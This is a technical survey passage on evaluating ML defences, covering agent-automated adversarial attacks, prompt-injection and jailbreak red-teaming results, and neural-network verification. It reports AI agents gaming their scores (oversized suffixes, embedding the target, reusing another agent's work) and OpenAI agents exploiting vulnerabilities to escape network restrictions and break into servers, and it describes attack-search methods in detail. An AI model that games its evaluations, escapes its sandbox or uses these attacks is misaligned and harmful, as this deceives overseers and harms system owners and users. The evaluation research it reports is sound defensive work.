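The best version, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). In 20 of its 40 failures, it got stuck at the first step, before it had computed a gradient. Many defences altered the image in ordinary Python code that was hard to convert into array operations. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct function but did not recognise it as correct, because the outputs never matched exactly.

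Old software caused many of the failures. Sixteen defences used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. On the other 35 defences, the best agent's success rate was 31%.

The remaining failures are better evidence of whether agents can adapt an attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take steps towards a repair but never found the right one. In one case it wrapped the troublesome operation in code that returned the sum of the pixel values as the gradient. The code ran without errors, but this gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. Neither the defence's paper nor a published paper explaining how to break the defence helped the agent.

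The attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. An agent took about 20 to 45 minutes per defence on one graphics processor.

These figures come from March 2025. In the version published at the ICML conference that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the teaching ones. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%, so some agents must have broken defences that others did not.

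There appear to be no published results for models from 2026. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, and they probably understate what current agents can do, because so many of the failures were programming problems.

There is also evidence that agents can adapt attacks after reading a defence's code. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes a test of coding assistants, such as Claude Code, on three defences against *prompt injection*, in which text from a third party redirects a language model that reads it. The assistants worked out each defence's logic and hidden instructions from its code, then wrote attacks tailored to that defence. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%.

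### Agents that rewrite the attack algorithm

An agent can also improve the general methods that evaluators use. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents this task for attacks on language models.

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The attacks in this study add a short string of tokens, the suffix, to the model's input to make it produce a chosen target. If the target has tokens t₁ to t_T, the attack looks for a suffix x that makes this loss as small as possible:

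L(x) = −(1/T) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target. PGD does not apply directly because an attacker can only replace a token with another token, not adjust it slightly like a pixel value. Researchers have published many methods for searching the possible replacements, and the agents' task was to find a better one.

The agent works in a loop:

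1. Read the existing methods and their results.
2. Write a new method as a program.
3. Run it on a set of training targets, with a fixed limit on computation.
4. Look at the result and start again.

In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 did this 100 times. The targets were random strings of ten tokens, so a method could not succeed by exploiting the meaning of the text. The agent worked on three small language models, and the researchers moved it to the next when progress stopped.

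An agent that works on the same few targets for a hundred rounds may find tricks that work only on those. Panfilov and colleagues therefore scored the finished methods on *held-out* targets, which the agent never had access to, and on two language models not used in the run. They compared these methods with 33 published ones. They also tuned the settings of the best 25 published methods with Optuna, a standard optimisation program, giving each method 100 trials.

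The agent's sixth method already beat the best result from this tuning. The next table shows losses on held-out targets for one of the agent's two best methods, the tuned human-made method with the lowest average loss, and the best human-made method for each model.

| Language model | Agent's method | Best human-made method overall | Best human-made method for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
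| Llama-2-7B | 4.49 | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 3.27 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B (held out) | 1.41 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B (held out) | 0.77 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Average | 1.85 | 2.51 | 2.00 |

The agent's method was better on average, but not on every model. On Llama-2-7B it did worse than several human-made methods, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, a published method did much better without any tuning. An evaluator would still want to run several attacks and keep the best result for each model.

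Panfilov and colleagues then tried the methods on a realistic task that the agents had not worked on, attacking Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. Each test put an ordinary instruction in the trusted part of the input and an injection in the untrusted part, and the attack succeeded if the model replied with a fixed word. The best agent-made methods succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best earlier automated method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. Panfilov and colleagues had reported 56% for the best existing method in an earlier abstract, so the agents' lead seems to depend heavily on how well the older methods are run.

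This was a white-box test, and the attacker could also choose the input tokens directly. Some of the suffixes may turn into different tokens when written out as text, so they might not work for an attacker who can only supply text.

In a separate experiment, agents also found stronger attacks than the existing methods on a model that filters unsafe messages.

### Where the agents' ideas came from

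The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a training loss of 0.12 on Qwen-2.5-7B when it could study all 33 published methods, but only 2.12 when it was given just one, a well-known method from 2023. At those losses, the attacked model gave each target token a probability of roughly 89% and 12%, respectively. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, with losses of 1.06 and 6.03. The agents given one method still had internet access, and Claude used it to find another published method.

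Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. One of the agent's methods had 46 variants that differed only in their settings. Claude and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently combined the same two published ideas. Panfilov and colleagues found few new ideas, mostly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as changing some tokens at random after a period without improvement. They suspect their set-up is partly responsible, because the agent could only test complete attacks, whereas a person would also try half-formed ideas and look at why they failed.

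This is close to what Yao and colleagues did with A3, except that the agent could read and rewrite the parts itself. The approach was enough to beat the published methods on average, which suggests that researchers had not been using existing methods as well as they could have.

The agents sometimes improved their score without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points and began each attempt from the previous best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the gains did not carry over to the held-out targets.

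Testing on held-out targets did not expose every shortcut. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target, so it could start with the target inside the suffix. This version had a held-out loss of 0.04, better than any genuine method the agents produced for that model. It was no use as a general attack, and it did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned human-made methods. The researchers told the agent not to use the trick and left the result out of their main comparison. In another run, the GPT-5.5 agent found a Claude agent's work on the same computers and tried to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

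The loop allows people to step in if the agent gets stuck or raises its score without improving the attack. The agent wrote the attacks, but a person still had to recognise which improvements were real.

### An attack that experts had missed

*Claudini* leaves open whether AI can find attacks that need a new idea. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

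HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible if anyone could find one efficiently, but they had not established whether this was possible for HAWK. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a previously unused symmetry and built an attack on it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

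The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in lattice cryptography, supervised the agents. The researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second kept working on it and made it succeed.

Finding an unknown weakness in HAWK's published design is similar to finding one in a machine-learning defence, so the result makes it hard to argue that only people can devise new attacks. However, HAWK is not itself a machine-learning defence, and skill in mathematics may not carry over fully to messy research code. The result also suggests that the AutoAdvExBench agents had very small budgets. The most expensive cost $3.74 per defence, less than 1/25,000 of what Anthropic spent on HAWK.

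### Why finding attacks suits automation

All these systems depend on checking attacks automatically. For an image classifier, this takes one run of the defended model and no understanding of how the attack works. An agent can try thousands of bad ideas, since rejecting each one takes little compute, and use the resulting scores to improve its attacks.

Anthropic's researchers found one of the model's two main results much easier to verify than the other. The HAWK attack can be run in full, so they could check whether it recovered the key. The other result was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. That attack needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

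No similar check exists for a successful defence. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) points out that a software repair which stops one exploit may fail against the next. Likewise, a defence that an agent has failed to break may fail against the next attack. The planted adversarial examples described earlier help somewhat, since an evaluator can test an agent's attack on them like any other attack.

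The check has to be beyond the agent's control. An agent that can edit the defence's code may find it easier to weaken the defence than to attack it. A separate program should therefore test the agent's images on a clean copy of the defence, as in the corrected attack by Zhang and colleagues. The agent's computer also needs to be isolated. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards were looking for the solutions to a benchmark. They used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get round network restrictions, and broke into servers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

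### Agent-run attacks as a minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues propose requiring every new defence to withstand attacks that agents develop in a loop like theirs. They argue that if a defence cannot, its claim to robustness is not credible.

Most research groups could afford these runs. Each used five graphics processors and a subscription costing between $20 and $200. One GPT-5.5 run took about 19 minutes per experiment, or around 32 hours for 100 experiments. Such a rule would also give the defence's creators, who have often chosen weak attacks, less say over which attack is used.

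Their best-known result supports the proposal less than it may seem to, because the methods that defeated Meta-SecAlign were developed on other models, with no knowledge of how that defence works. They are better general-purpose attacks, closer to an improved AutoAttack than to an attack adapted to one defence. The tests in which agents read the defence's code are more relevant, as is the safety filter experiment, in which the agent worked directly on the model under attack.

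Deciding what counts as passing is harder, because automated attackers vary widely in strength. If the minimum bar accepted any automated attacker, a defence could pass because the attacker was weak. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents an attacker that adapts prompt injections to a defence without seeing inside it, and reports that fixed tests often overestimate how well defences work. But *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, reports that AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks when run with one language model. *APEX* left the result out of its reported tests for that reason, noting that the finding applied only to this combination of attack and model. Leaving out a weak attack is reasonable if a stronger one takes its place.

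The defence DRIFT shows how much the choice of attacker could matter. It was one of the three defences in *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, where coding assistants read the code and substantially raised attack success rates. According to *AutoPI* (2026), AutoDojo's attack succeeded against DRIFT less than 10% of the time. The tests differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but someone could cite AutoDojo's result and truthfully say that DRIFT had withstood an automated adaptive attack.

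*AutoPI* recommends that evaluations report which attack techniques they covered and the results for each type, as well as the overall success rate. For an attack run by an agent, readers would also need to know which model the agent used, how much computation it had, which existing methods it started from, whether it could see the defence's code and when a person intervened.

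## Testing the defences of language models

Tests of language models often lack a clear limit on what the attacker may change and a simple way to check whether the attack worked. Tests of image classifiers have both, since they limit how far each pixel may change and the tester can check the label. The two main kinds of attack tested on language models are prompt injection, where the attack comes from a third party's text, and the *jailbreak*, where a user gets the model to break its developer's rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

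### What changes when the input is text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with images.

For images, a small perturbation budget keeps the right answer fixed. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, so the attacker may only make changes too small to alter what the picture shows. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was. The robustness claim becomes

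J(f(x)) = 0 for every input x that the attacker may send

where f(x) is the model's output, and J is 1 if that output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise.

Researchers have not agreed on how J should be defined. Rando and colleagues point out that even people have trouble judging harm, since a non-expert cannot easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. They also describe an attacker who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the attacker has learned nothing, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count the attack as a success.

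Success is easier to define for prompt injection, because the attacker often wants the model to take a particular action, such as paying the wrong account, and a program can check whether it did. Evaluators usually replace the perturbation budget with limits on where the attacker can write, what they can see and how many attempts they get.

Searching for attacks is also harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and the attacker cannot move gradually from one to another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient method for text, estimates which token swaps will help and then tries them. With standard settings, it runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix. Even then, it usually optimises a stand-in for harm, such as the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing. Rando and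 colleagues concluded that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts, whereas programs had long been better than people at attacking images.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that evaluators of language models had also forgotten some of the lessons from images. Most defences had faced only a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose optimiser with little computation and no knowledge of the defence. The researchers attacked twelve of them with methods that all follow the same loop:

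1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Send them to the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Use them to update the attacker or the pool of candidates, and repeat.

They used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they make new candidates.

- **Gradient attacks** replace tokens as GCG does. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
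- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to attack. The model gets five tries in each session and sees the defended system's output and a score after each. After 32 sessions on the same target, a training step makes the more successful behaviour more likely.
- **Search** keeps a varied pool of candidates. One language model rewrites promising ones, eight at a time, and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
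- **People** write an attack, watch what the system does and revise it.

The table gives the best automated result for each defence. The search figures are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, where the agent ran Llama-3.3-70B.

| Type | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, which marks what text to trust | Search | 99% |
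| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO, an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ, against prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign, against prompt injection | Search | 96% |
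| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed every time |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but none of the defences in the table withstood an attacker who adapted. The benchmarks differ, so the table does not rank the defences.

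The two secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check, because some of its injections happened to work only in the first run. With information about how MELON works, the search soon produced injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

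The researchers still made many of the decisions themselves. They chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat each defence. For the reinforcement-learning attacks, they also wrote a scoring rule for each defence and gave the attacking model the methods section of the defence's paper. They left out defences such as CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of their scenarios.

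The results also depended heavily on the model behind the defence. A fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a score of 0% on that model doesn't measure what a defence adds. Search succeeded against the same model 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one, though the 81% figure excludes some tasks that were impossible under that defence.

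Some defences that appeared to protect the agent also made it much less useful. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. An agent that does less is harder to misuse, so an attack success rate needs to be read alongside a measure of useful work.

### A contest between people and a search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants wrote prompt injections and watched the agent's actions, but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Together they broke every scenario, while the fixed attack broke none.

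Both people and the search program attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, and the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had only one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it.

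The average success rate of attempts was a poor guide to the strength of a defence. Contestants' attempts succeeded 9.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% of the time when PromptGuard also filtered its inputs. A filter is unlikely to make injections easier, so the difference more likely reflects who tried each version and how often they resubmitted variations of a working attack.

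### Adapting attacks cheaply

The attacks in the twelve-defence study took a lot of computation and expert work. *AutoDojo* tests how far an attacker can get with much less. Its attacker sees only how often an injection succeeds. It starts with existing injections and repeats three steps:

1. A language model looks at the best attempts so far and suggests why they worked or failed.
2. It writes a new injection based on that diagnosis.
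3. The program plants the injection where the agent will read it during several different user tasks, and counts the successes.

After six rounds, the program returns the best new injection. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences had kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero. The adapted attack did better against all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions the agent may take. These are some of the results on that model:

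| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so these defences still gave some protection against this attacker. But the attacker was much weaker than the one in the twelve-defence study, where search succeeded 49–71% of the time against PIGuard and 81–94% against Protect AI, depending on the model. The two studies used different tasks and models, and also gave their attackers different resources. The stronger attacker could make 800 queries for each scenario and had access to the filter's confidence score, while the weaker one had to find a single injection that worked for several user requests.

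*AutoDojo* also compares its attacker with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same small number of trials. Against PIGuard, its attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time and the next best 18.1%. However, two of the four earlier attacks train their attacking model by reinforcement learning, and *AutoPI* notes that such attackers often need tens of thousands of queries for training. The comparison therefore shows which attack is best with few trials, and that attack may not be the best for a final evaluation. Against some weak defences, the adapted attack did worse than the fixed one, because the program can only return a new injection. An evaluator should therefore run the fixed attacks too.

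The wording of the user's request also affects how well an attack works. If the user names the exact action, an injected instruction stands out. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, an injected task can look like one more item. Against PIGuard, the adapted attack succeeded on 17.3% of tasks where the user had specified the action in full, and on 54.2% of tasks where the agent had to find the action in the text it read. A defence's overall score can therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks in the benchmark.

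### Attacks over several rounds

A test with one attempt per target misses much of what an adaptive attacker can do. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let language models attack one another in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds each. Only the attacker retained memory of earlier rounds.

| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
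| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the current version of the paper. The ICML 2026 abstract gave a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, for 15 rounds. In both versions, success was still rising when the tests stopped, so 15 rounds did not reveal every weakness.

Attack success depended on the attacker's memory as well as the number of tries. In three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 tests. Without that history, it failed in all 36, although it still had 15 attempts each time. Memory also helped the defender. In another set of tests, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against a defender that started afresh and 31.5% against one that remembered the conversation. Attackers who can open a new session for every attempt therefore have an advantage that a test of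 one long conversation would miss.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of inputs, which worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials but on a different model in only 11.8%. This helps explain why a fixed list of old attacks can make a new model look safe.

The averages over all 21 scenarios hid large differences between scenarios, so a developer choosing a model for one of these tasks would learn little from them. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a secret in 38 of 60 tests and Gemini in 12 of 60. When the attacker forged an authority's approval, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 tests and against Opus in none.

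### Success within k attempts

Developers increasingly report the share of targets on which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. If attempts on target i succeed independently with probability pᵢ, then over N targets this is

success within k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The success rate at k = 1 does not determine the rate at higher k. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections in a test by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt on every target had the same 4.7% chance of success, the later figures would be about 38% and 99%. The lower result at 100 suggests that some targets were much harder to break than others. An attacker who learns between attempts can instead raise the success rate above what a constant chance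 would give, as in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes later results from Anthropic on a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

A model's environment can matter more than the number of attack attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% figure to 57.1%.

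The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios for browser agents with safeguards. If the scenarios are a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the attacker used in the test.

### Errors by automated judges

All these percentages depend on who or what judges whether an attempt succeeded. For jailbreaks, the judge is often another language model, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attacker may fool the judge as well as the model. If the defence includes a filter similar to the judge, the two tend to make the same mistakes, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score while letting harmful answers through.

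An automated attacker can exploit these errors, much as the agents in *Claudini* found shortcuts to better scores. Against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score without showing a real weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the attacks by hand for such exploits. In their contest, human judges ruled on appeals after the automatic check turned out to make mistakes.

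Programs that check actions also make errors. Jain and colleagues found that their rules could miss a secret the model had included in a refusal, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. The rules could also wrongly count a failure when a model approved code that it had repaired, which makes the defence look weaker. Reviewing only the attacks marked as successful will reveal the wrongly counted failures but not the missed secrets.

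False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 20 really succeed. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes, it records about 100 false successes. The measured success rate is then 1.2% instead of 0.2%, and five out of six recorded successes are wrong. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on saved human attacks from an earlier contest, the only recorded success was a grading mistake.

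That contest also shows how many choices a single figure can depend on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model rated how well the agent's reply hid this from the user. To count as a success, the attempt needed a reply that scored more than 7 out of 10. The organisers took this threshold from earlier contests and did not test it on this data.

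Contestants broke all 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but contestants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submitted attempts succeeded.

### People against trained attackers

The newest large comparison of people and programs reverses the 2025 result. OpenAI built GPT-Red by training an attacking model against a varied group of defending models. The attacker received a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders received one for resisting it and finishing their original task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses. This training took about as much computation as the final training stages of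 OpenAI's recent commercial models.

The researchers then rebuilt the scenarios from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, which GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when used as the attacker, with no special training and no chance to test its attack first.

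The two comparisons measure human success differently. The 2025 study counted a scenario as a human success if any contestant broke it. Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, so the 13% does not show how many scenarios the whole group could have broken. GPT-Red had also trained against earlier OpenAI models. The result is good evidence that a trained attacker now beats the average human attempt on a fixed scenario, but weaker evidence that it beats the best person in a large contest.

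An early version of GPT-Red also found a new type of attack, in which the injected text imitates the defending model's own reasoning. Another research group discovered it independently at about the same time. OpenAI reports that attacks of this type succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

That training makes GPT-Red a less independent test of the newer model. GPT-5.6's results vary widely with the test:

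| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Saved human attacks from the 2025 contest | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the contest scenarios, average per attempt | Under 4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |

The first result covers only a fixed list of saved attacks, so it does not show that people could no longer break the model. Anthropic reported the last result, in which another evaluator still found many weaknesses when it allowed several attempts.

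Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not cover. Its tests fix the attacker's goal and the place where the attacker can write, so it has little chance to discover that a different part of the system is vulnerable. Many automated attackers also rely on a language model that may refuse to write the attack, a limitation human testers do not have. Jain and colleagues recommend human testing partly for that reason.

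Human testing is still affordable for many developers. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes showing untrusted text to an agent as an image. To test this defence, seven hired experts spent 144 hours attacking both it and the ordinary text version. They submitted 2,894 strategies, and 386 worked against at least one model. The work cost about $20,000, or roughly $52 per successful strategy. The researchers combined these results with those of automated attackers, so an attack found by either counted.

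According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of its public prompt-injection contest in April, June, July and August 2026. Several AI developers were also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, which pays people to find prompt injections that work against the agents their customers use.

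## Computing a certificate

The two main ways to compute a certificate are verification and randomised smoothing. A verifier works through the network layer by layer to calculate limits on the network's output. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's predictions on thousands of noisy copies of the image, counting each prediction as a vote and deriving a guarantee from the result. A verifier's guarantee does not depend on chance, but it is hard to obtain for large networks. Smoothing works for networks of any size, but its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong and covers the majority vote instead of the original network.

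### Bounding the margin

To use a verifier, the evaluator first writes down the property to prove. For each wrong class i, the *margin* is z_y − z_i, the logit of the correct class y minus the logit of class i. The image is robust if every margin stays positive for every allowed change.

The verifier computes a lower bound on each margin over all the allowed changes at once. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, an image counts as certified only if the lower bounds on all its margins are positive. A negative lower bound does not show that an attack exists, because the true minimum may still be positive.

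The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a range for every value in the network, starting with the allowed range of each pixel and moving forward through the layers. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the upper end for each input with a negative weight. It uses the opposite ends to find the highest value. ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

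Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and this margin:

m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.25

Neither x + 1 nor x is negative here, so the margin is (x + 1) − x − 0.25 = 0.75 for every x. Interval bounds put the first term between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the lower bound is 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25, which does not prove that the margin is positive. The bound is too low because it combines the first term at x = 0 with the second term at x = 1, although x cannot have both values at once.

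Cutting the range in half reduces this error:

| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 − 1 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

The bound is positive in both halves, which together cover every allowed x, so the property is proved. With four equal pieces the bound would be 0.5, and with more pieces it would approach 0.75.

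*Linear bounds* avoid much of this error by tracking how each value depends on the input. In the example, they keep x + 1 and x as expressions, so the two x's cancel and the bound is exactly 0.75 without any splitting.

They become inexact when the input z to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. ReLU then has a bend inside the range, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If z is between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then for any α from 0 to 1

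αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line passes through the bend with slope α. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Poorly chosen slopes can make the verifier fail to prove robustness, but they cannot make a network look more robust than it is, as a weak attack can.

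Cullen and colleagues note that linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, while intervals apply to more kinds of network. Both methods use more time and memory as networks grow.

### Splitting until the proof succeeds

Even the best slopes may not be enough. Let x be between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

The true minimum is 0.1, but the best linear bound is −0.15. If the verifier treats x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases, the first ReLU is linear in each. The linear bound is then 0.1 in both cases, which proves the property.

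*Branch and bound* turns this into a general procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If it is positive, the region is finished.
2. Look for a point in the region where the margin is zero or negative. If there is one, it is a counterexample, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by treating a ReLU's negative and positive cases separately.
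4. Repeat the procedure on both parts.

The property holds once every part has a positive bound. Halving input ranges suits networks with few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts, so for images verifiers usually split on ReLUs. Splitting on ReLUs can also take too long, since 30 undecided ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. But the verifier can often prove a large group of combinations with a single bound. Much of the skill in designing a verifier lies in choosing which ReLU to split next.

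A *complete* verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Branch and bound on ReLUs can be complete because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, and standard methods can find the exact minimum of a linear function. An *incomplete* verifier, such as one that computes linear bounds once without splitting, may stop without an answer even when the property is true. A complete verifier may also do this if it has a time limit.

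### The 2026 verifier competition

Developers of verifiers can enter their tools in a yearly competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest one, held in July 2026. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total, and each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

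A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a timeout earned nothing. A wrong answer lost 150 points, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had a better than 15 in 16 chance of being right. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which made the maximum total 2,400.

On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, a tool called NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems, but the penalty for 86 wrong answers reduced its score for that benchmark to zero. It finished fourth overall. Without that penalty, it would have finished third by about one point.

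The organisers usually didn't know the right answers in advance. When tools gave conflicting results, the tool that reported the property as false had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers tested on the network. A false proof could therefore earn points if nobody found a counterexample.

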